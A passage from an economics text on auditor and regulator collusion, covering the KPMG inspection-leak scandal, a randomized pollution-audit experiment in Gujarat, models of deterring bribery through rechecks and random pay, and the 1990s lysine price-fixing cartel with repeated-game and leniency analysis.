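KPMG had done badly in these inspections and wanted better results. In 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB employee, who brought confidential lists of planned inspections. His former colleague Cynthia Holder passed him more information while she was seeking a job at KPMG, and then joined the firm. Jeffrey Wada, who had stayed at the PCAOB and been passed over for promotion, leaked the selections for 2016 and 2017 and sent Holder his CV.

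The 2016 list arrived after KPMG had issued its opinions but before the deadline for completing the files. Senior partners had staff review the audits on the list and improve the paperwork. The safety inspectors Melville Dalton described gave factory managers much the same advantage by telephoning before they visited. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner heard that her audit was on the new list and reported the leak. KPMG told the regulators and dismissed those involved, including the head of its American audit practice.

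In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million and admitted the facts. The settlement also covered cheating on internal training tests, some of them about ethics. Staff had shared answers, and some had lowered the pass mark so that colleagues could pass with less than a quarter of their answers correct. The same year, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. A judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Other participants pleaded guilty.

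The wire-fraud charge depended on the inspection lists being property. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held in another case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a government agency's confidential regulatory plans are not property for this purpose. The convictions of Middendorf and Wada were overturned on that reasoning. Although the leak itself was never in doubt, the courts found, as with Andersen, that prosecutors had applied a statute too broadly.

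Holder and Wada colluded with a firm they were supposed to inspect, helping it while hoping it would hire them. The PCAOB as a whole did not collude, since its inspections were the target of the scheme. Sarbanes-Oxley had required audit partners to wait before joining their clients but had not required PCAOB inspectors to wait before joining the firms they inspected.

The PCAOB's position as regulator has since weakened. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the measure did not belong in a budget bill. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. The SEC then approved a 2026 budget for the board of about $362 million, about 9 per cent less than the year before. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent his career at Ernst &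 Young, one of the Big Four firms, which the board inspects every year.

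## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues (2013) tested how auditors behave when clients neither choose nor pay them, which the American studies of auditing could not show. They worked in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India where many highly polluting plants must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes the two-year experiment, in which the economists assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other engineers to repeat some of their measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, and the plants polluted less.

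### Buying a clean report

In 1995 farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring polluting plants to submit outside audits. The state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, already inspected plants, but it was responsible for about 20,000 of them. It had too few staff to inspect them all, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a grant-making organisation that helped to fund the experiment. The board, acting for the public, is the principal here, the plant is the agent, and the auditor is the monitor.

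An auditor spent about a day at each plant in each of three seasons, measured its air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could remove auditors who filed false reports. A plant that did not submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

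Plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or roughly $200 to $300. Among plants that disclosed what they had paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees. Textile plants were by far the most common kind in the study, and a proper audit of one cost around 40,000 rupees because it took three visits and laboratory tests. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported. An auditor known for leniency could expect more work and could undercut honest competitors because he spent less on laboratories.

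The board thought the reports were unreliable and hardly used them. Manufacturers cited this neglect when they asked the High Court to abolish the audits. The court refused in 2010 and ordered the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office" (quoted in Harvard Kennedy School, 2016).

### Four changes

The experiment covered all 473 plants that the researchers judged subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. All were small or medium-sized. A random draw put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

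| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers drew lots |
| Source of the fee | The plant | A central fund |
| Size of the fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None | One reading in five, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, which the researchers called *backchecks*. They tested for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically ten days after the auditor. The auditors knew that one reading in five would be rechecked but not which ones.

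In the second year the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

To judge the old system, the researchers also needed to know the true pollution at plants that still chose their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, they had the colleges measure pollution at a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors or giving the results to the board. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again, this time at 408 plants across both groups.

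### Readings just under the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting comes from readings of soot and dust in boiler chimneys, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors working under the old rules reported 73 per cent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and 7 per cent as over it. The colleges found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

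The colleges' readings did not bunch just below the limit as the auditors' did. They should have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if a captured regulator had set the limit where most plants could meet it. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did. An auditor had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, so Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors wrote down a number slightly below the limit because it was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

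Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about four-fifths, but did not end false reporting. For soot and dust, auditors still placed 39 per cent of plants just under the limit, whereas the colleges found 14 per cent there.

Nine audit firms in the first year and fifteen in the second worked under both sets of rules at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old ones. Neither better auditors joining the scheme nor the extra income can explain that difference, since the same firms did both kinds of audit and had the extra money whichever plant they were visiting.

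The old system can fairly be called collusion, because the auditors changed their conduct once plants could no longer reward them with work. Some of their earlier misconduct was also idleness, which suited both sides because it made audits cheap. Unconscious bias, which Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore found among American accountants, seems a weaker explanation. It might lead an auditor to accept a client's optimistic estimate, but it would not lead one to invent a reading for a chimney that nobody had sampled.

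### Cleaner plants, but few more legal ones

Plants under the new rules cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the improvement was in waste water. The change in air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, puts the overall cut at 28 per cent, but the journal article gives it only in standard deviations. The four economists belong to J-PAL's research network.

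The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones, and they were still over the limit afterwards. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than one case in ten. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than seven cases in ten. Plants far over the limit therefore had much more reason to fear an honest auditor than plants slightly over it. Better monitoring made plants respond to the penalties the board imposed, which were much milder than the law allowed.

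The estimate of 0.21 depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimated improvement fell to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because the same plants had bad records and high levels of other pollutants.

Duflo and colleagues estimate the benefit of the reform at $7,300 per plant and its cost at $1,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. For example, the cost of cleaning up includes equipment but not the expense of running it.

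### Which change did the work?

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered, because each plant under the new rules got the whole package. The researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. If the fee rose without rechecks, an auditor could keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings. With rechecks but no random assignment, the auditor would still need to please the next client. If auditors were randomly assigned at the old fee, the fee would not cover the laboratory work.

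Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling through 2009, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of 2010, when the bonus for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened under the old rules. This suggests that the bonus helped, but everyone under the new rules got it at the same time, so something else that changed that winter could have contributed. The evidence that rechecks mattered is weaker. Late in the experiment, auditors became more accurate at plants under the old rules after the colleges had checked another of the auditors' clients.

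The higher fee probably did more to make honest work affordable than to reward it. It was 21,000 rupees above the average under the old rules, but travelling to the plants and testing the samples properly cost about 26,000 rupees more than inventing the numbers. An average auditor who switched to real measurements therefore made slightly less money, so the fee gave auditors little extra income to protect.

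The experiment also lasted only two years, a short time in which to learn how to cheat a new system. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineering colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were rechecking. In each year, roughly three in ten plants submitted no audit, under both sets of rules, so the board would have lacked reports on many plants even if every audit had been accurate.

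### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. The board then introduced random assignment and fixed fees. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither the auditors nor the board's officials can influence the choice. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) carries a notice that the board would again allot auditors at random for 2020–21.

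Gujarat did not keep the rechecks. 3ie found in 2019 that officials were reading the auditors' reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Several officials said that rechecks were still planned. None explained the delay, though 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. A later report by India's national auditor, the CAG, also describes the board assigning auditors each year and scrutinising what they submit. But an official who only reads a report cannot tell whether a reading of 140 was measured or invented. Without rechecks, the board also cannot base bonuses on accuracy. It has therefore kept two of the four changes, and nobody has tested those two without the others.

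Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but kept letting plants certify themselves. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors and forbid them to accept gifts from the companies they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company that runs the project among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Government inspectors keep their existing powers, and if an inspector's report conflicts with an auditor's, the inspector's prevails. The provisions on assignment, fees and conduct do not call for random rechecks.

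### Sending a second auditor

Random assignment stops a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but the plant can still try to bribe the one it gets. The auditor is more likely to refuse if someone may check his work. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée studied such checks in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (1993). In their model, a company can use an internal auditor, who may collude with the manager, and an external auditor, who will not collude but costs more. The company can save money by sending the external auditor only occasionally, to deter the internal one from colluding.

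Some invented figures show how this saves money. Suppose breaking the law is worth 60 to a plant, an outside auditor charges 50 a visit, and the regular auditor would lose 300 if a visit exposed a false report. Sending the outside auditor to one plant in five, chosen at random, costs an average of 10 per audit instead of the 50 it would cost to visit every plant. The regular auditor then expects to lose a fifth of 300, or 60, by lying, so he will not lie for less than 60. A plant that has to pay him that much gains nothing by breaking the law.

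The arrangement works only if an outsider stays honest and the regular auditor has 300 to lose, usually because his job is worth that much to him.

### Hiding the monitor's pay

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) proposes a cheaper way to make bribery unattractive. The principal pays each monitor a random amount and keeps it secret from the people being monitored, so a plant that wants to bribe its auditor does not know how much to offer. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues had shown that a side deal can also fail when the monitor is uncertain about the agent.

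In the simplest version of the model, an offence is worth π to the agent, and prosecution costs her *k*, which is more than π. The monitor sees whether she has offended. If he hides an offence, the principal finds out with probability *q* and dismisses him, and he loses his pay *w*, most easily understood as the amount he earns above what he could earn elsewhere. He has no scruples, and the agent makes him a single offer. He accepts any bribe larger than *qw*, the pay he expects to lose, and otherwise reports honestly.

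Let π be 60, *k* be 100 and *q* be one in five. If bribery were impossible, the principal would not need to pay the monitor anything extra, because an offender would gain 60 and lose 100. When bribery is possible and everyone knows the monitor's pay, an offender can buy the monitor's silence for slightly more than a fifth of that pay. The principal has to raise the required bribe to 60 to make the offence pointless, so *w* must be 60 ÷ ⅕, or 300. The general formula is *w* = π/*q*.

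Now suppose that pay varies and the agent knows only the odds. Let *F*(*w*) be the share of monitors who earn *w* or less. A bribe of *b* works on the monitors who earn up to *b*/*q*. If it works, the agent keeps π − *b*. If it fails, she is prosecuted and ends up with π − *k*, which is a loss of 40 in the example. Her average result is

π − *k* + (*k* − *b*) × *F*(*b*/*q*).

The principal wants this to be no more than zero for every possible bribe. Writing *qw* for *b* and rearranging gives

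*F*(*w*) ≤ (*k* − π) / (*k* − *qw*).

The cheapest scheme puts as many monitors on low pay as this condition allows, so the two sides of the condition are equal. In the example, no bribe is worth offering if *F*(*w*), the share of monitors paid *w* or less, is 40 / (100 − 0.2*w*) for pay between 0 and 300. Two-fifths of monitors then get nothing extra, half get 100 or less, and two-thirds get 200 or less.

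| Bribe | Share of monitors who accept | Agent's result if accepted | Agent's result if refused | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | 40% | +60 | −40 | 0 |
| 20 | 50% | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| 40 | 67% | +20 | −40 | 0 |
| 60 | 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The average cost of the scheme is the sum of 1 − *F*(*w*) over every level of pay from 0 to π/*q*. Integrating gives

(1/*q*) × [π − (*k* − π) ln(*k* / (*k* − π))].

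With these figures, hiding the monitors' pay cuts its cost from 300 to 5 × [60 − 40 × ln 2.5], or about 117. Ortner and Chassang write the logarithm as ln(1 + π/(*k* − π)), which is equivalent.

A much simpler scheme achieves most of the saving by paying 300 to six in ten monitors and nothing extra to the rest, an average of 180. Ortner and Chassang compare this with Operation Ampscam in New York, in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them, so contractors could no longer assume that an inspector would be cheap to bribe.

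The scheme works only if plants do not know what their auditors earn. A plant that knew its auditor earned nothing extra could break the law and buy his silence for almost nothing. An auditor must therefore have no way to prove what he earns, and he probably should not return to the same plant year after year, since the plant would learn how large a bribe he requires. The principal also has to keep her promise to pay some auditors well, even though she could quietly put them all on low pay. Ortner and Chassang point out that a fixed payroll budget helps, because she then gains nothing by changing the odds of high pay.

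Ortner and Chassang note that the same reasoning applies if the principal varies scrutiny instead of pay. This may be more practical, since few employers would want to defend setting salaries secretly at random. In the example, a board could pay every auditor 300, recheck some of them one time in five and others rarely or never, and tell each auditor, but not the plants, which rate applies. By the same arithmetic, the average recheck rate would fall from 20 per cent to about 8. Under the new rules in Gujarat, the rate was one in five for everyone, and it was public knowledge.

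### When random pay backfires

The simple case assumes that monitors differ only in their pay. Real monitors also differ in conscience and fear of disgrace, which an agent cannot see either. When Ortner and Chassang add each monitor's private reluctance to lie, which he weighs along with the pay he might lose, random pay can make matters worse.

Suppose an agent offers 60, the chance of detection is still one in five, and the principal can afford an average of 100 per monitor. If every monitor gets 100, each expects to lose 20 by lying and accepts the bribe if his private cost is below 40. If half the monitors get nothing and half get 200, the unpaid monitors accept if their private cost is below 60, and the paid monitors accept only if theirs is below 20. The better scheme depends on how many monitors fall into each range, as two invented workforces show.

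| | Private cost below 20 | Below 40 | Below 60 | Accept with equal pay | Accept with random pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly scrupulous monitors | 5% | 20% | 45% | 20% | 25% |
| Mostly unscrupulous monitors | 40% | 60% | 70% | 60% | 55% |

Among the scrupulous monitors, cutting pay exposes many people whom a moderate wage would have kept honest, while raising it protects only a few more. Among the unscrupulous ones the effect is reversed. In general, equal pay is best if each increase in the bribe wins over more monitors than the last one did, all the way up to the cost of prosecution. Random pay is best if each increase wins over fewer. (In mathematical terms, the cumulative distribution of private costs is convex in the first case and concave in the second.)

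Many workforces will fit neither description. Ortner and Chassang's rule covers some of them. If monitors all earn the same and the offenders' best bribe is no more than half the cost of prosecution, some form of random pay will reduce crime. But to apply the rule, a principal would need to know the going rate for bribes, and most don't.

### More reports, less crime

A regulator that tried random pay for a year could not judge it by the number of offences reported, because that number depends both on how many plants offend and on how many auditors refuse to hide it. Suppose 40 plants in 100 break the law and auditors report a quarter of them, which makes 10 reports. If a good reform cuts the number of offenders to 20 and auditors report three-quarters of them, reports rise to 15 even though offences have halved. If a bad reform raises the number of offenders to 60 and auditors report only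 one in ten, reports fall to 6, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that the reform worked. Ortner and Chassang prove that, when a principal moves from equal to random pay on the same budget, a rise or fall in reports is compatible with either a rise or a fall in crime.

They also show how to use reports to judge whether a change in monitors' pay would reduce crime. If monitors already earn different amounts in secret, plants treat them all alike, so any difference in how often they report must come from the monitors. For example, monitors on low pay might report an offence at 4 per cent of plants, those on middling pay at 10 per cent and those on high pay at 20 per cent. Moving a few monitors from middling pay to low and high pay in equal numbers would raise their average reporting rate from 10 to 12 per cent, if the plants behaved as before. The bribes plants now offer would fail more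 often and fewer plants would find it worth breaking the law, so a small change in that direction should reduce crime. The method doesn't require knowing the penalty, the chance of detection or the monitors' scruples, but it cannot predict the effect of a large change.

Over the two years of the Gujarat experiment, auditors under the new rules were 15 percentage points less likely than those under the old ones to report a reading as legal, and they reported higher pollution on average. Without the colleges' measurements, the board would have had good reason to conclude, wrongly, that the reform had made the plants dirtier.

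## The lysine cartel: competitors who stopped competing

Buyers in an ordinary market rely on rivalry among sellers, rather than an auditor, to keep prices fair. If one seller charges well above cost, another can take its customers by charging slightly less. When the sellers offer identical products, have the same costs and can all expand, they keep undercutting each other until the price falls to cost. Each seller restrains the others only because it wants their customers, so buyers lose this protection if the sellers agree to leave each other's customers alone.

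From 1992 to 1995 the five main producers of lysine, an amino acid added to pig and chicken feed to speed growth, colluded. Feed manufacturers choose a lysine supplier almost entirely on price. Two documents describe the cartel in detail. *United States of America v. Michael D. Andreas and Terrance S. Wilson* (2000) is the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's ruling on the appeals of two convicted executives. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2001) reconstructs the companies' dealings meeting by meeting.

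### A price war and a factory tour

Until 1991 three companies made all the world's lysine: Ajinomoto and Kyowa Hakko of Japan, and Sewon of South Korea. They periodically fixed its price, which at times reached $3 a pound. Then Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), an American grain processor, opened a plant in Decatur, Illinois, that roughly doubled the world's capacity. A second Korean company, Cheil Jedang, also entered the market, and the price fell to about 70 cents.

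The competition benefited buyers, but ADM did not intend to keep competing. Its former president, James Randall, had a saying: "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy." According to the European Commission, ADM signalled to the older producers that it would rather gain its market share through coordination than a price war. It offered to let them inspect the new plant and sold at low prices to show them how much a price war would cost them.

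ADM, Ajinomoto and Kyowa met in Mexico City in June 1992, partly to stay outside the reach of American antitrust law. They quickly agreed to raise the price to $1.05 a pound by October and $1.20 by December, but could not agree on how much each company would sell. ADM wanted a third of the market. Ajinomoto, the market leader, thought this was far too much and doubted that ADM could make that amount. In September, ADM responded by showing Ajinomoto officials, including an engineer, around its Decatur plant.

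The price rose to $1.05 without a deal on volumes, then fell in the spring of 1993. Executives later testified that, without quotas, each company had a reason to undercut the agreed price, and the others had to match the lower price or lose sales.

### Quotas, telephone calls and compensation

In October 1993 Michael Andreas, ADM's vice chairman, met Kazutoshi Yamada of Ajinomoto in Irvine, California. Andreas threatened to flood the market unless ADM could sell more than it had the year before. He settled for less than a third of the market and a large part of its future growth. At a meeting in Tokyo in December, the companies worked out how many tonnes each would sell in 1994. Cheil stayed away because it wanted a larger quota, and joined in March after the others raised its quota from 14,000 tonnes to 17,000.

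| Company | Quota for 1994, as agreed in Tokyo | Share of expected sales |
|---|---|---|
| Ajinomoto | 84,000 tonnes | 34% |
| ADM | 67,000 tonnes | 27% |
| Kyowa Hakko | 46,000 tonnes | 19% |
| Sewon | 34,000 tonnes | 14% |
| Cheil Jedang | 14,000 tonnes | 6% |

Each company would telephone its monthly sales to Kanji Mimoto at Ajinomoto. A company that exceeded its quota would have to buy lysine from those that had sold too little. This made discounts pointless, and Mimoto testified that under this arrangement "lowering the price is very silly". Suppose a company cuts its price from $1.20 to $1.15 a pound and sells 5,000 tonnes over its quota. If it then has to buy 5,000 tonnes from its rivals at $1.20, it loses five cents on every extra pound.

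The scheme relied on honest figures from companies that had good reason to understate their sales. Sewon wanted one accounting firm to check everybody, while Ajinomoto and Kyowa wanted each company to use its own accountants, much as the Gujarat plants had chosen their own auditors. Sewon said it would accept 34,000 tonnes only if an independent audit confirmed the sales its rivals claimed for 1992, and otherwise insisted on 37,000. The companies never settled the matter. When they compared figures in January 1995, every company reported 1994 sales fairly close to its quota.

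The lysine producers also needed an excuse to keep meeting, so they set up a working party within a European trade association and circulated false agendas, one of which listed animal rights and the environment. ADM explained that they could attend the official meeting, have someone book a hotel suite, and quietly tell the others where to go.

The cartel members' own sales staff were harder to manage. ADM warned Ajinomoto that salespeople are competitive by nature and would cut prices unless their employers kept firm control of them. Andreas advised the Japanese to take pricing decisions away from their local agents. He also worried that customers would "cheat" by claiming that other producers had offered lower prices, an ordinary bargaining tactic in a competitive market.

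### What happened to prices

The American price stayed at the agreed level in January and February 1994, and the figures reported to Mimoto suggest that prices held until May. In Europe the companies kept missing their targets.

| Meeting | Going price in Europe (German marks per kilogram) | Price the companies set |
|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | 5.00 | 5.30 |
| March 1994 | Below 5.00 | 5.20 |
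| June 1994 | Below 4.70 | 5.10 |
| December 1994 | 4.40 to 4.50 | 4.90 |

Even the lowest of these prices was well above the 3.20 marks the companies had set as their European price in June 1993. The cartel did not cause the whole increase. Feed makers can use soya meal instead of added lysine, so they will pay more for lysine when soya is expensive. Floods on the Mississippi destroyed much of the American soya crop in the summer of 1993.

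Connor (1998) estimated that the lysine producers and a similar citric acid cartel that also included ADM overcharged American buyers by at least $250 million in 1994 and 1995.

Sewon was meanwhile enlarging its plant, and demanded 50,000 tonnes for 1995. ADM threatened to push the price down to $1.30 a kilogram, well below the $2.20 Sewon was budgeting for. Kyowa suggested buying Sewon out. Sewon replied that it would cooperate on prices but not on volumes, and by April 1995 it was selling more than its share. The others protested strongly, lowered the European target price to 4.50 marks, and kept meeting.

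### An embezzler's tapes

Mark Whitacre, who ran ADM's bioproducts division, attended the cartel's early meetings. In 1992 he began stealing from ADM through false invoices, and eventually took at least $9 million. To hide the thefts, he told Andreas that Ajinomoto had planted a saboteur in the Decatur plant and that an Ajinomoto engineer would name the saboteur for $10 million. Andreas's father Dwayne, who headed ADM, believed the story and called the CIA, which passed the matter to the FBI.

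An FBI agent asked to tap Whitacre's telephone to record the next demand. Whitacre, who knew there would be none, confessed to the hoax and, to save himself, agreed to help the FBI investigate price fixing. Over the next two and a half years he made between 120 and 130 tapes, and the FBI secretly filmed cartel meetings. He was a difficult witness who failed lie-detector tests, told his gardener that he was an FBI mole, and continued to embezzle.

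The FBI raided ADM's offices in June 1995, which ended the cartel. Ajinomoto began destroying its records in Tokyo, but Mimoto had forgotten about some reports at his home and later gave them to the FBI.

The following summer Ajinomoto, Kyowa and Sewon's American subsidiary agreed to plead guilty, pay more than $20 million in total and testify. According to the Department of Justice's *Archer Daniels Midland Co. to Plead Guilty and Pay $100 Million* (1996), their cooperation led to ADM's own guilty plea that October. ADM's $100 million fine was then the largest in an American criminal antitrust case. It consisted of $70 million for lysine and $30 million for citric acid, as the Los Angeles Times' *ADM Probe Goes On Despite Settlement* reported. In 2000 the European Commission fined the five companies €110 million, which a court later reduced to €103 million, according to a statement in Times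 Higher Education's *Competition* (2006).

A jury convicted Whitacre, Andreas and Terrance Wilson, the head of ADM's corn-processing division. The trial judge sentenced Andreas and Wilson to two years in prison. The appeals court held that they deserved longer for leading the conspiracy, and their terms rose to about three years.

Connor estimated that public penalties, private damages and legal costs in the lysine and citric acid cases totaled over $740 million, about three times his minimum estimate of the American overcharge. A penalty three times the gain deters a cartel only if the cartel expects at least a one-in-three chance of being caught. The companies also overcharged buyers outside the United States, so their total gain was larger and the chance would have to be higher.

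### When keeping the bargain pays

No court would have enforced the Tokyo quotas, so each company needed its own reason to respect them. Economists explain this with a model in which the same rivals meet repeatedly. In each period, a firm earns *C* if everyone colludes. If it undercuts the agreed price, it earns a larger amount, *D*, until the others respond. All the firms then compete forever, and it earns only the competitive profit, *N*.

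A firm also cares less about money it will receive later. Its *discount factor*, δ, is the value it places today on one dollar in the next period. At an interest rate of 10 per cent per period, δ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. By keeping the bargain, a firm earns

*C* + δ*C* + δ²*C* + … = *C*/(1 − δ).

By cheating, it earns

*D* + δ*N* + δ²*N* + … = *D* + δ*N*/(1 − δ).

Keeping the bargain pays if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives *C* ≥ (1 − δ)*D* + δ*N*, which rearranges to

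δ ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *N*).

The numerator is a cheat's immediate gain, and the denominator is how much it loses when competition follows one period of cheating. *Triggering Inspections* gives this comparison in general form, and *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) works it out for equal firms that sell identical goods.

Suppose the firms can make 100 between them in each period by colluding, and nothing by competing. Two equal firms earn 50 each. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns almost 100, so the discount factor δ must be at least (100 − 50)/(100 − 0), or ½, for collusion to last. With five firms, each earns only 20 but could still take almost the whole 100, so δ must be at least 80/100, or ⅘. In general, *n* equal firms need a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/*n*. Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because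 each firm earns less by colluding and gains more by undercutting the others.

These conditions are easier to meet than they look. A discount factor of ⅘ corresponds to an interest rate of 25 per cent per period, and a period lasts only until rivals notice a price cut and respond. If that takes a month, five firms can collude unless they are so impatient that they would borrow at 25 per cent a month. Interest rates still seem to matter at the margin. Among more than 500 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high.

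The calculation holds whether or not the firms have spoken to each other, so the same condition applies to tacit collusion, including any that pricing software might learn.

The model assumes that a company that cheats can supply the whole market, but Sewon could not. Its quota was 34,000 tonnes and its planned capacity was 50,000, so cheating could have raised its profit by almost half. If competition would have left it with no profit, Sewon needed a discount factor of only about (50 − 34)/50, or 0.32, for keeping to its quota to be worthwhile. With so little to gain from cheating, it should have been easy to keep in line.

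The cartel's weak point was its threat of a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues stress that retaliation must hurt the cheat and must also be worth carrying out once someone has cheated. A price war would have hurt Sewon, but it would have cost the other four members far more than Sewon's extra tonnes did. ADM made the threat repeatedly, and Sewon was probably right not to believe it.

### Secret discounts

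The model also assumes that rivals notice every price cut. Spagnolo, in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, cites George Stigler's 1964 argument that secret price cuts make cartels unstable. A lysine producer that lost an order could not be sure whether a rival had offered a discount or the customer had switched to soya meal.

Suppose the others notice cheating with probability *q* in each period, and that competition again leaves no profit. A cheat now earns *D* until they notice, which is worth *D*/(1 − δ(1 − *q*)) on average. For *n* equal firms *D* is *n* times *C*, so collusion lasts only if

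δ ≥ (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1 + *q*).

| Chance of noticing a cheat each period | Two firms need δ of at least | Five firms need δ of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| One in two | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| One in four | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| One in ten | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The table exaggerates the temptation to cheat, because four companies that lost all their customers to the fifth would notice. In practice, a company that cheats gives discounts to a few buyers, which earns it less but is easier to hide.

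Shared sales figures help the producers tell whether they lost sales because demand fell or because one of them took the others' customers. If all five report sales down by a tenth, customers have probably switched to soya. If four report a fall and the fifth a rise, the four know which producer to confront. This is one way explicit colluders can do better than tacit ones, as they did in Awaya and Krishna's model. A cheating producer can lie about its sales, which may be why Sewon cared so much about who did the audit.

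### Rewarding the first to confess

Under the policy the Department of Justice adopted in August 1993, the first company to report a cartel before an investigation begins automatically escapes criminal prosecution, as do its executives who cooperate. A company can also qualify after an investigation has begun. This kind of leniency programme makes cheating on a cartel more attractive, because a member that cheats can also report the cartel and avoid the penalty.

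In the two-firm example, suppose the authorities have a one-in-ten chance of catching the cartel in each period, and a firm they catch pays a fine of 100 and earns nothing afterwards. A colluding firm earns 50 per period minus an expected fine of 10, and the cartel has a nine-in-ten chance of surviving to the next period, so collusion is worth 40/(1 − 0.9δ). Without leniency, a firm that cheats earns 100 minus the same expected fine, or 90. With leniency, it confesses and keeps the 100. The minimum discount factor that sustains the cartel rises from 0.50 without enforcement to 0.62 with enforcement, and to 0.67 with leniency as well.

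Leniency adds less here than ordinary enforcement, and it depends on that enforcement because if the authorities never caught anybody, a cartel member would have no fine to escape and so no reason to confess.

The offer matters more once an investigation is under way. Suppose two firms face a fine of 100 each, and prosecutors have a 30 per cent chance of proving the case without a confession. If both firms stay silent, each expects to lose 30. If only one confesses, it loses nothing and its partner pays 100. If both confess, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50. Each firm therefore does better to confess, whatever it expects its partner to do.

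If the cartel is still profitable, however, a firm that confesses also gives up future profits, which may be worth much more than the fine. Firms are therefore likely to confess mainly when the cartel is failing or already under investigation, and this seems to be what happens. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015) estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of American applicants came forward after an investigation had begun. In the European Commission's cartel decisions from 1996 to 2014, the figure was 184 of 338.

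None of the lysine companies reported their conspiracy before the raids either, even though the new American policy took effect in the middle of it. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Ajinomoto offered to help the European Commission prove the cartel's existence in July 1996, a year after the FBI had ended it.

A generous leniency programme can even encourage collusion. If companies that confess second or third also get large discounts, every member of a cartel can expect a smaller penalty when the cartel collapses.

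### Counting cartels that nobody has found

It is hard to measure whether leniency reduces collusion, because nobody knows how many cartels exist. A rise in the number of cartels discovered, like a rise in the pollution auditors report, does not show whether offences have become more common. The cartels that prosecutors find may also be unrepresentative, since the best-hidden ones never enter the records.

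Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, found a way around part of this problem by modelling how firms form cartels, abandon them and get caught. He used the model to work out how a successful leniency programme would change the number of discoveries over time. An initial jump in discoveries suggests better detection, and a later fall below the starting level suggests deterrence. Suppose, for example, that there are 100 cartels and prosecutors find 10 per cent of them each year, which makes 10 discoveries. If leniency raises that share to 16 per cent, discoveries rise to 16. If it also deters firms from forming new cartels, the number of cartels might gradually shrink to 50, and discoveries would fall to 8.

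Miller tested this using every American cartel indictment and information (a criminal charge brought without a grand jury) from a 20-year period spanning the introduction of the 1993 policy. Discoveries peaked after the policy began and then declined. His estimates and statistical tests were consistent with a higher rate of detection and a lower rate of cartel formation.

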